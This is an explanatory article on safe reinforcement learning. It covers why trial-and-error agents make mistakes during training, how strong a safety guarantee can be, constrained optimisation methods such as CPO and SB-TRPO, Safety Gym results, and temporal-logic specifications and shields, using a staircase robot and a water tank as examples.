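# Safe reinforcement learning: avoiding catastrophic mistakes during training

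## Why learning by trial and error causes mistakes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make decisions by letting it try actions and rewarding the ones that turn out well. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models. The agent usually starts with no knowledge of its task and improves by acting, observing the result and adjusting, so it finds out which actions are bad by taking them.

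Mistakes during training are often harmless, as when a program loses ten thousand games of Go while learning to play well. But a program learning to fly a real helicopter cannot crash it ten thousand times, and the subfield of safe reinforcement learning exists for tasks like this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because many methods produce an agent that is safe only once training ends.

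### How an agent learns

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the rewards.

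The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. García and Fernández write it as a list of four items, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T gives the state that follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state, often with some element of chance, and the reward function R gives the number the agent receives for it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, whatever route the agent took to get there. The goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

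$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $H$ is the last step, and the expectation averages over all possible random outcomes while the agent follows π. Many versions also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

An agent that knew the transition function T and the reward function R from the start could compute a good policy without taking any actions, but a reinforcement-learning agent normally knows neither. At each step, it observes one transition and one reward for the action it took, and learns nothing about the other actions it could have taken.

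The agent has to explore, which means taking actions that don't look best given what it knows, in order to learn about them. A simple method, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. A more deliberate method, R-max, treats any untried action as if it had the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that neither method has a mechanism for avoiding dangerous states. It adds that a strategy that follows one plan over many steps could do more harm than random actions, because following a bad plan consistently takes the agent further into danger.

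### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a small cleaning robot can move north, south, east or west on a landing that its designers have divided into squares. It gets 10 points for reaching the charging dock, loses 100 for falling down the staircase on the east side, and gets 0 for every other move. The designers know about the staircase and have included the penalty in the reward function, but the robot has no map and receives the penalty only after it falls.

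A common learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every combination of state and action. The number estimates the total reward that will follow. All entries start at zero, and after each step the agent moves one of them part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In this formula, r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, here 0.1. γ is set to 1 to keep the sums simple.

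Suppose the robot reaches the square at the top of the stairs before it has found the dock. All four entries for that square are 0, so going east looks as good as turning back, and the robot has a one in four chance of going over the edge. If it does, the entry for "east" becomes 0.1 × (−100), or −10. The other three directions now look better, so the robot has learned to avoid the edge, but only after falling.

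A larger penalty would not have prevented the fall. A penalty of a million would lower the entry to −100,000, but only after the fall. Before it, the entry would still be 0. Two copies of the robot with the same random numbers but different penalties will make the same moves up to and including the first fall.

The robot can fall again after its first fall. If it keeps exploring with ε at 0.1, it makes a random choice one time in ten and therefore steps east from the top square about one time in forty. Over a hundred visits to that square, the chance of at least one more fall is about 92 per cent, however low the table's entry for that step. Experiments have confirmed that agents keep making the same mistakes despite heavy penalties.

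The number of falls rises again if the decisive mistake comes earlier than the fall. Suppose the floor at the top of the stairs is so slippery that the robot slides over the edge whatever it does there. The mistake is now stepping onto the slippery square. Q-learning passes a penalty back one square at a time, and only through the highest-valued action in the next square. The robot will try each of the four directions, falling every time, before all four entries stand at −10. The entry for stepping onto the slippery square drops to −1 on the fifth visit, but by then the robot is on the square and falls again. It therefore falls at least five times before it has any reason to stay away.

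A better learning rule might let the robot learn with fewer falls, but it cannot guarantee that the robot will learn without falling. Suppose there is a second building, identical except that the floor continues to the east and the charging dock is there. Until the robot first moves east from the last square, it has seen the same things in both buildings, so it must behave the same way in both. If it goes east, it will find the dock in the second building but fall in the first. If it never goes east, it will not fall in either building, but it will never find the dock in the second. To tell the buildings apart without risking a fall, it needs information from another source, such as a floor plan or a person at the top of the stairs.

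García and Fernández argue more generally that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge from outside its own interaction with its surroundings. Random exploration has to visit a bad state before anyone can label it as bad. Even after nearly falling, with one wheel over an edge, a robot learns something only if a designer has already penalized tilting. Amodei and colleagues are more optimistic that little outside knowledge is needed. For example, they note that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

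### When one mistake is too many

R Documentation's *Cliff_walking* describes a textbook example, a grid of 4 by 12 squares in which the agent loses 1 point for every step. If it falls off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The agent can fall any number of times during training and still finish with an excellent policy.

A catastrophic mistake is an action or outcome that is unacceptable even once, even in the first minute of training. A merely poor action earns less reward than a better one would have, and the agent has to take some poor actions in order to learn. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office cleaning robot. It should experiment with ways of mopping, including poor ones, but it should never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

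People have to decide for each task which mistakes are catastrophic and which are tolerable, since no formula can do it for them. Irreversibility is a useful but imperfect sign of catastrophe. García and Fernández stress that dangerous states are often traps from which the agent can never get back to good behaviour. But a permanent scratch on a wall may be tolerable, while an injury is neither trivial nor acceptable even if the person fully recovers.

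An ordinary reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so enough small gains can outweigh a rare disaster. García and Fernández reproduce Matthias Heger's example of two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but returns only 44 + 2γ in the worst case. The second has an expected and worst-case return of 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, risking the much lower return to gain one extra point on average.

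That example concerns the policy an agent ends up with. A method can make the final policy safe without making training safe, or the reverse. García and Fernández found that most methods that build risk into the agent's objective aim for a safe final policy. Such an agent may keep returning to dangerous situations until it has estimated the risk correctly. This may be enough for an agent that trains entirely in simulation, but not for a helicopter learning in the air. A 2009 reinforcement-learning competition scored helicopter controllers on their performance after the learning phase, but the winning entry also happened to crash less during learning, because it began from copies of controllers that already flew without error.

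Training without accidents can still produce an unsafe policy. A robot that trains behind a barrier at the top of the stairs doesn't fall down them, but it may never have learned to stay away from the edge. Without the barrier, the finished policy could be dangerous.

### Two ways of knowing in advance

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes in his survey *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that avoiding all mistakes during training requires either a formal specification of what a mistake is or an overseer who can identify mistakes before the agent makes them. Without either, the agent has no way to avoid a mistake in a situation it has never encountered.

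A specification is a statement precise enough for a program to check, for example that the robot never enters a staircase square. Given a specification and a model of how the robot and the floor behave, a program can work out that moving east from the top square leads to a forbidden square, so the robot doesn't have to fall to learn this. But someone must have thought of the staircase beforehand, and the model must describe the floor correctly.

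A person watching the landing can stop the robot when it turns towards the stairs, even without a written rule against it. Such oversight works for dangers that nobody listed, provided that the overseer is watching, recognises the danger and reacts in time.

Other kinds of advance knowledge can reduce the number of mistakes, perhaps to very few, but Shah's two conditions seem hard to get around if the aim is no mistakes at all. Demonstrations by a competent teacher help a great deal at the start, but García and Fernández warn that later exploration can take the agent into states that no demonstration covered. Simulation lets the robot fall without damage, but somebody still has to build the staircase into the simulator and mark the fall as bad, which amounts to writing a model and a specification. Amodei and colleagues also expect that some exploration in the real world will probably always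 be necessary. Shah himself mentions teaching an agent from people's preferences about hypothetical behaviour that it never carries out, which looks like oversight ahead of time.

Meeting them for "literally all" mistakes seems to him prohibitively hard. He gives no argument at that point, but a simple one supports him. A specification that ruled out every poor action would be a complete description of good behaviour, and an overseer who recognised every poor action would already know the best one, so the agent would have little left to learn. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, but a room contains many other things it could break, including the walls and electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to identify them all.

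Shah observes that people do not meet such a standard either. He suggests preventing only catastrophic mistakes, and otherwise making sure that an AI system is always trying to do what its users want, which he calls intent alignment. This narrower goal is much easier to achieve, since the staircase robot might need only a handful of prohibitions. But for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, Amodei and colleagues think there could be too many ways to fail for designers to guard against each one.

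### How researchers took up the problem

Both halves of the dilemma were in the literature before Shah stated it. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how to avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that exploration causes. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, records situations that the agent has come through safely. When the current state is more than a set distance from every recorded situation, a teacher takes over. They tested it on automatic car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and a business-management task. In the 2015 survey, they conceded that by the time the agent exceeds that distance, it may be too late for the teacher to help.

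García and Fernández's survey divides the field into two branches. Methods in the first change what the agent maximises, for instance by optimising the worst case or adding a constraint. Methods in the second keep the objective but change how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge or a measure of risk. The second branch matters more for preventing the first fall. It includes teachers who step in when they see danger, and a method by Alborz Geramifard and colleagues in which the agent, before acting, checks the action against a function that marks each state as allowed or forbidden. García and Fernández found difficulties with both approaches. Constant supervision may be impractical, and the same teacher can intervene in one situation but not in a very similar one. The checking function has to be correct, and it requires at least partial knowledge of how the system behaves.

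*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the question to a wider audience a year later. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed "safe exploration" among five practical research problems and called it arguably the most studied of the five. It also reported that engineers mostly hard-coded the avoidance of known disasters. A robot helicopter, for example, might override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this adequate where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They also saw limits to human oversight, because an agent may explore too often or too quickly for a person to judge its actions. For oversight to work, the agent would have to be good at recognizing which of its actions are risky, and would need something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

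More recent work has developed these ideas into specific methods. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, lists constrained learning, "restraining bolts" that steer an agent away from unsafe behaviour, and shields, which filter out dangerous actions before the agent can take them.

Designers who have to train an agent under these conditions first decide how strong a guarantee they need, because a promise of no falls and a limit on the average number of falls call for different methods. They then turn to the specification. With a specification and a model, a program can compute a shield. Machines that move continuously need a safety filter, a related device that changes an action only as much as safety requires. An environment that nobody has modelled yet calls for more cautious exploration. If the designers cannot write a specification, they have to organise oversight,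 using a person who blocks dangerous actions, an agent that asks for help when it is unsure, or, for language-model agents, automated monitors working alongside people. Whichever safeguard they choose, they have to test it and count the mistakes that get through before they can sensibly decide whether to rely on specification, oversight or both.

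## Deciding how strong a guarantee is needed

Designers who call a training method safe may mean that accidents will be rare on average, that an accident is unlikely over a stated period, or that there will be none. The agent can have hundreds of thousands of accidents even when the weakest of these guarantees holds, so it makes sense to decide which guarantee is needed before looking at algorithms.

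### Three strengths of guarantee

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the agent commits a violation at step t, meaning that it does something forbidden, and 0 otherwise. $H$ is again the last step. An expected-cost constraint limits the average number of violations to some number d:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

A probability constraint limits the chance that even one violation occurs in the whole period to some small number δ:

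$$\Pr\left[c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t \le H\right] \le \delta$$

A zero-violation guarantee sets that chance to nothing:

$$\Pr\left[c_t = 1 \text{ for some } t \le H\right] = 0$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, all of which are versions of these three. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of applications where researchers want the strictest version. Even that version holds only when its assumptions do, so a proof that assumes a dry floor doesn't apply when the floor is wet.

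An expected-cost constraint limits the average number of violations, but not how they are spread across runs. Suppose the limit is an average of 10 unsafe steps per run. A robot that scrapes along a wall for 10 steps in every run meets it, and so does one that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and spends 1,000 steps crushing something in the hundredth. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to the usual measure because it counts infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also looking at the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps.

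The constraints are related, though. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and that sum is also the expected number of events. Wachi and colleagues use this to show that

$$\Pr\left[\text{any violation}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of violations}\right]$$

A limit of 0.01 expected falls also keeps the chance of any fall at or below 1 per cent, but a limit of 25 expected falls doesn't restrict that chance at all, because a probability can't exceed 1.

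Designers also have to decide whether the guarantee must cover training or only the final policy. Wachi and colleagues sorted algorithms by which of these their safety proofs cover. Of the algorithms they list that learn by acting under expected-cost constraints, only DOPE has a proof that covers training. Most of the algorithms they list for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step have such a proof. But a strict constraint does not guarantee safe training, because some methods achieve zero violations only at the end of training. An agent that learns entirely from recorded data cannot cause an accident during training because it takes no actions, but someone must first collect enough data.

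### How small risks add up

In most papers H is the end of one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish. A training run contains thousands of episodes, and someone who wants no accidents in training has to count all of them. If each step carries the same small chance p of a violation, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}$$

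A robot that makes 20 decisions a second takes ten million steps in less than six days. If each step has a one in a million risk of a violation, there will be ten violations on average in that time, and the chance of no violations is about 1 in 22,000.

| Risk per step | Chance of at least one violation in ten million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9.5% |
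| 1 in a billion | 1.0% |

Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent therefore requires a risk of about one in a billion per step. If the risk varies from step to step, the sum of the individual risks is still an upper limit on the chance of any violation.

The same calculation applies to whole episodes. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of an accident per episode will have about a hundred accidents over 10,000 episodes, though that rate may look respectable in a results table. Some shields (explained in a later section) permit any action whose calculated risk is below a threshold, and their designers have to consider the length of training when setting it.

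### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Most research on safe reinforcement learning with neural networks has used the expected-cost constraint. Its mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost function C and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

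where J(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. With few states and a known model, a standard technique called linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Without a model, the agent has to estimate both totals by acting.

Many algorithms discount costs as they discount rewards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a discount factor of 0.995, at which a violation at step 1,000 counts for less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start. Such discounting may be reasonable for rewards, but a fall down the stairs is just as bad at step 1,000 as at the start.

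A fixed penalty, like the staircase robot's 100 points for a fall, is simpler than a limit, but its size is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ignored the zone and accumulated huge penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

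Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They take their name from the Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets the price of one unit of cost, and they repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Compute the average reward and the average cost per episode.
3. Change the policy a little to increase reward minus λ times cost.
4. Raise λ if the average cost was above d and lower it if it was below.

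The last step follows the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

where α is a learning rate. Suppose d is 25, α is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the first batch averages 75 unsafe steps per episode. The first change to the policy ignores safety completely, because the price is still 0. Then λ rises to 0.5, and from then on an unsafe step costs the agent half a point. The price keeps rising until the average cost falls below 25.

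λ therefore lags behind the agent's behaviour. In the circle task, the ant roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run properly and its costs shot up faster than λ could rise. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting λ at 1,000 for a much simpler robot, which kept costs within the limit but could badly reduce the reward. They point out that a method of this kind is guaranteed to meet the constraint only once training has converged, not while the agent is still learning.

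### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues presented Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) as the first general-purpose policy search method to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the last one, nearly satisfies the constraint. In each round, CPO calculates from scratch how far it can change the policy without exceeding the limit, rather than carrying over a penalty weight from the previous round.

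The algorithm first runs the current policy, whose neural network has parameters $\theta_k$, and collects a batch of experience. From this it estimates how a small change in the parameters would affect reward (a gradient g) and cost (a gradient b), and how far the present cost is above or below the limit, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$. It then solves

$$\max_\theta \; g^T(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta$$

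CPO looks for the policy change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps predicted cost within the limit. Here H is a matrix and δ is a small number, and neither has its earlier meaning. Together they define a "trust region" around the current policy, within which action choices change so little that the predictions should still be roughly right. If no policy in the region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward for that round and takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. Finally, it shortens the step until the change is acceptable according to estimates from the batch.

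The guarantee comes with an error term. After an exact update, the expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε measures how much the new action choices alter expected future cost in the worst-affected state. With the settings in the experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the fraction comes to about 5,600 times ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 200, so the bound means something only when ε is below about 0.035. It explains why small steps are safer, but it's too loose to certify a real training run.

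In practice, CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. On simulated tasks with a point-shaped robot, an ant and a humanoid, it stayed approximately within the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method it was compared with often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. In most of the tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by training a second neural network, also on the agent's own failures, to predict whether the agent would reach an unsafe state within the next few steps, and counting states where it predicted this toward the limit.

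### Why a cost limit does not prevent mistakes in training

If the staircase robot incurs a cost of 1 for each fall, every batch of experience before its first fall has an average cost of 0. This is below the limit, so a Lagrangian method keeps λ at 0. CPO estimates that b is 0 and that the robot is well within its limit, so the constraint rules out nothing. Like Q-learning, both algorithms learn about the danger only from falls, although a neural network may generalise from the first staircase to a second.

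The limit also permits violations, so meeting it would not be good enough if each violation did serious real-world harm. In one of the CPO tasks, the agent collects apples and has to avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. Each round of training used 50,000 steps in episodes of 15 steps, or about 3,300 episodes. CPO tracked the limit almost exactly in this task, and an agent exactly at the limit would hit about 330 bombs in every round.

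Setting d very low doesn't solve the problem either. To keep the chance of any accident below 1 per cent over 10,000 episodes, the expected number of accidents per episode has to be around one in a million. An algorithm that looks at 30 episodes at a time will almost always count zero violations at that rate, and also at a rate a hundred times higher, so it has nothing to correct until an accident happens. Testing has the same difficulty, which a later section discusses.

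### What Safety Gym measured

The best-known test of these methods is *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. The announcement gave the long-term aim as algorithms that are safe even while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 environments with safety constraints. A point-shaped robot, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving "gremlins". The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

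Ray and colleagues counted the steps that included an unsafe interaction and set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained the simpler robots for ten million steps, so a run that met the limit on average could include 250,000 unsafe steps. For Doggo, which trained ten times as long, the figure is 2.5 million. Nobody meant these numbers as acceptable accident rates for real robots.

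The paper did insist on accounting for safety during training. It recommended reporting the cost rate (total cost divided by total steps) alongside the final policy's reward and cost. It acknowledged that the cost rate is also an incomplete measure, since a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one.

They compared the constrained algorithms with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that received no information about costs. Averaged over the 18 environments, a Lagrangian version of PPO had about a quarter of the original's cost rate, but also about a quarter of its reward. Its final policies were close to the cost limit. CPO kept 78 per cent of PPO's reward but had 65 per cent of its cost rate, and its final policies went well over the limit. They acknowledged that this contradicted the earlier CPO results, which Achiam had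 also co-authored. They had left out the network that predicted trouble ahead, and their tasks were probably harder. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because there were only three runs per environment and the settings were tuned by hand.

The more important finding for training is that even the safer algorithms had thousands of violations. Ray and colleagues saw this as a basic limitation of standard methods that have no model or stored memory of past experience, because such agents "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". They thought methods with a model or a memory were more promising. A later section covers algorithms with proofs of few or no violations in an unknown environment, which need additional assumptions of this kind.

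### Setting the limit to zero

Jiaming Ji and colleagues took over and extended the benchmark in 2023 under the name Safety-Gymnasium, and most work on it has kept a positive limit on violations. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that this is wrong when a violation stands for a catastrophe, because no average number of collisions with people is acceptable. They also found that the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress varies widely, from around 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the easiest. Researchers therefore end up tuning the limit to make training work, when they should base it on what safety requires.

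Setting the limit on expected cost to zero turns the constraint into a zero-violation guarantee. Costs cannot be negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Researchers can then aim for strict safety with the algorithms they already have.

Those algorithms work badly when the cost limit is zero, however. In a Lagrangian method, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so λ can only rise. CPO spends much of its time in recovery steps and tends to find policies that avoid danger by doing nothing useful. Wagner and colleagues give a small example that can be adapted to the staircase robot. Suppose the dock is on the far side of the landing, and the robot could learn to cross safely but for now sometimes turns the wrong way halfway over. CPO never makes the robot more likely to step onto the landing, because that would raise the cost at its current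 level of skill. The robot may therefore learn to stay off the landing permanently.

In each round, their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, estimates the largest reduction in cost possible within the trust region and requires only a fixed share of it, usually 75 per cent. If the present cost is 40 and the best reachable cost is 32, the new policy must have a cost of 34 or less. The algorithm can use the remaining freedom to improve reward. It computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then mixes them with just enough weight on the cost step to achieve the required reduction. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version approaches the lowest possible cost, and the best reward available at that cost, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which uses neural networks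 and noisy estimates.

They trained each agent for 20 million steps and repeated every experiment with five random starting points. The table gives the share of episodes without violations at the end of training, and the average reward, for their method and for CPO with its limit set to zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violation | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: episodes without violation | CPO: reward |
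|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

SB-TRPO is clearly better at being both useful and fairly safe, but on Car Goal a third of the episodes still contain a violation. At that rate, the chance of ten episodes in a row without one is under 2 per cent. None of the methods Wagner and colleagues compared came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They suspect this is because violations give too sparse a signal and estimates from limited samples are too noisy, and they recommend adding other safeguards when the policy is deployed. They also set safe exploration aside entirely, assuming that training takes place in simulation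 or another setting where accidents do no harm. A limit of zero is a better target for the final policy, but the agent still commits violations while learning to meet it.

### When an average is good enough

A big practical advantage of expected-cost methods is that they don't need a model. The designer only has to supply a signal that indicates a violation when it happens, which is much easier than predicting every way it could happen. The algorithms also work with large neural networks and complicated robots. Ray and colleagues add that a separate cost function may be reusable, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

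Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward because they rule out more policies. For example, a robot that must never touch anything may not be able to work in a crowded storeroom at all.

A limit on average harm is a sensible guarantee when harm adds up, so that ten small incidents are about as bad as one incident ten times the size. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that battery use and mechanical wear are like this. The people responsible must also be able to cope with the violations that occur while the agent is learning. That is easy in simulation, and often possible in reality if the harm is mild and repairable. It helps if the limit corresponds to something outside the algorithm, such as the charge in a battery or a maintenance budget. When researchers loosened the limit on the zero-cost tasks to 15, the older algorithms became much less safe on the easier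 tasks without earning much more reward.

One machine can need more than one kind of guarantee. For the robot on the landing, an expected-cost limit would be enough for scuffed skirting boards, but its designers would have to forbid the stairs separately.

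## Writing down what counts as a mistake

The staircase robot must never be on the stairs. Before a program can check this rule, the designers have to define which sensor readings mean "on the stairs" and what "never" covers. Other rules depend on the order or timing of events, as when a robot has to wait until someone closes a gate. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers also use to verify hardware and software, is a common language for such rules.

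### A language for rules about time

An LTL formula describes a trace, which is a record of what is true at each step of a run that never ends. Its basic units are propositions, such as "on the stairs" or "valve open", that are true or false at each step. Formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators that refer to time.

| Operator | When it holds | Example |
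|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬stairs: the robot is never on the stairs |
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step | X dock: the robot is at the dock one step from now |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | F dock: the robot reaches the dock at some point |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | still U gate: the robot stays still until the gate is closed |

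"Until" is the hardest of these to get right. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, give the usual definition, in which σ is a trace and i a position in it:

$$\sigma, i \models p \,\mathbf{U}\, q \quad \text{iff} \quad \exists k \ge i: \; \sigma, k \models q \;\text{ and }\; \sigma, j \models p \text{ for all } i \le j < k$$

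The operators can be nested. G(r ∨ X g) means that at every step, either r is true or g is true one step later. If r means "the landing is empty" and g means "the robot is standing still", the formula requires the robot to be standing still one step after anyone is on the landing.

A safeguard works best with safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected from a finite stretch of behaviour. If a trace breaks such a rule, it does so by some particular step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The behaviour up to that step is called a bad prefix. "Never on the stairs" is a safety property because the first move onto the stairs breaks it. A rule with a time limit, such as a minimum time between two switches of a valve, is also a safety property.

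### The water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent has to learn to open and close the inlet valve in a way that saves energy. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

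With one step per second, the specification is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
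\end{aligned}$$

The top line requires the water level to stay within its limits. In the bottom line, "close ∧ X open" is true in the last second before the valve opens. If the valve is closed at second 0 and open at second 1, it must also be open at seconds 2 and 3, for three seconds in all. The middle line is the same rule for closing.

A program can check a trace against these formulas by converting them into a safety automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as it has read a bad prefix. Standard algorithms can do the conversion, but the valve rules are simple enough to convert by hand. The automaton only has to store the valve's current setting and the time since it last switched, and it can stop counting at three seconds.

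| Present state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Open, free to switch | Closed, free to switch |
| Closed, free to switch | Open for 1 second | Closed, free to switch |
| Open for 1 second | Open for 2 seconds | Error |
| Open for 2 seconds | Open, free to switch | Error |
| Open, free to switch | Open, free to switch | Closed for 1 second |
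| Closed for 1 second | Error | Closed for 2 seconds |
| Closed for 2 seconds | Error | Closed, free to switch |
| Error | Error | Error |

The valve's initial setting has no minimum time because the formulas apply only after a switch. Suppose the valve is closed for one second, open for two and then closed again. The automaton moves from "Start" to "Closed, free to switch", then to "Open for 1 second", "Open for 2 seconds" and "Error", so those four seconds are a bad prefix. To add the level limits, the designers only need to send the automaton to "Error" whenever the level is out of bounds.

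Whether closing the valve is allowed depends on when it opened, which the agent can't tell from the water level and the valve's current setting alone. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can receive the automaton's state as an extra input.

None of these formulas forbids opening the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, but three seconds of flow at 2 litres a second could then make it overflow. A program has to work out that consequence from the specification and a model of the tank, as the next section explains.

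### Connecting symbols to sensors

The automaton reads symbols, so the designers also need a labelling function that turns each state of the environment into symbols. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues use three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) label their version of the tank "low", "safe" and "high". Labels can be coarser than the rule behind them. Half a litre satisfies "level > 0" but falls in the lowest of the three bands, so an automaton that treats that band as an error is slightly too strict, which is better than being too lenient.

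A program can compare a water gauge's reading with a threshold, but a neural network often has to decide from a camera image whether a label such as "collision" or "person ahead" applies. Any proof then applies to the labels. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, warns that a guarantee of never reaching a state marked "collision" does not ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the network mistakes a person for a shadow, "person ahead" never appears in the trace, and the robot can hit the person without violating any formula.

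Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied this problem in an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image. They used conformal prediction to replace this single estimate with a set of possible positions. The method uses labelled images held out from the network's training to calculate how large the set must be to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The aircraft may then take only actions that are safe for every position in the set. But that probability is guaranteed only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and a different policy may take the aircraft to different parts of the taxiway.

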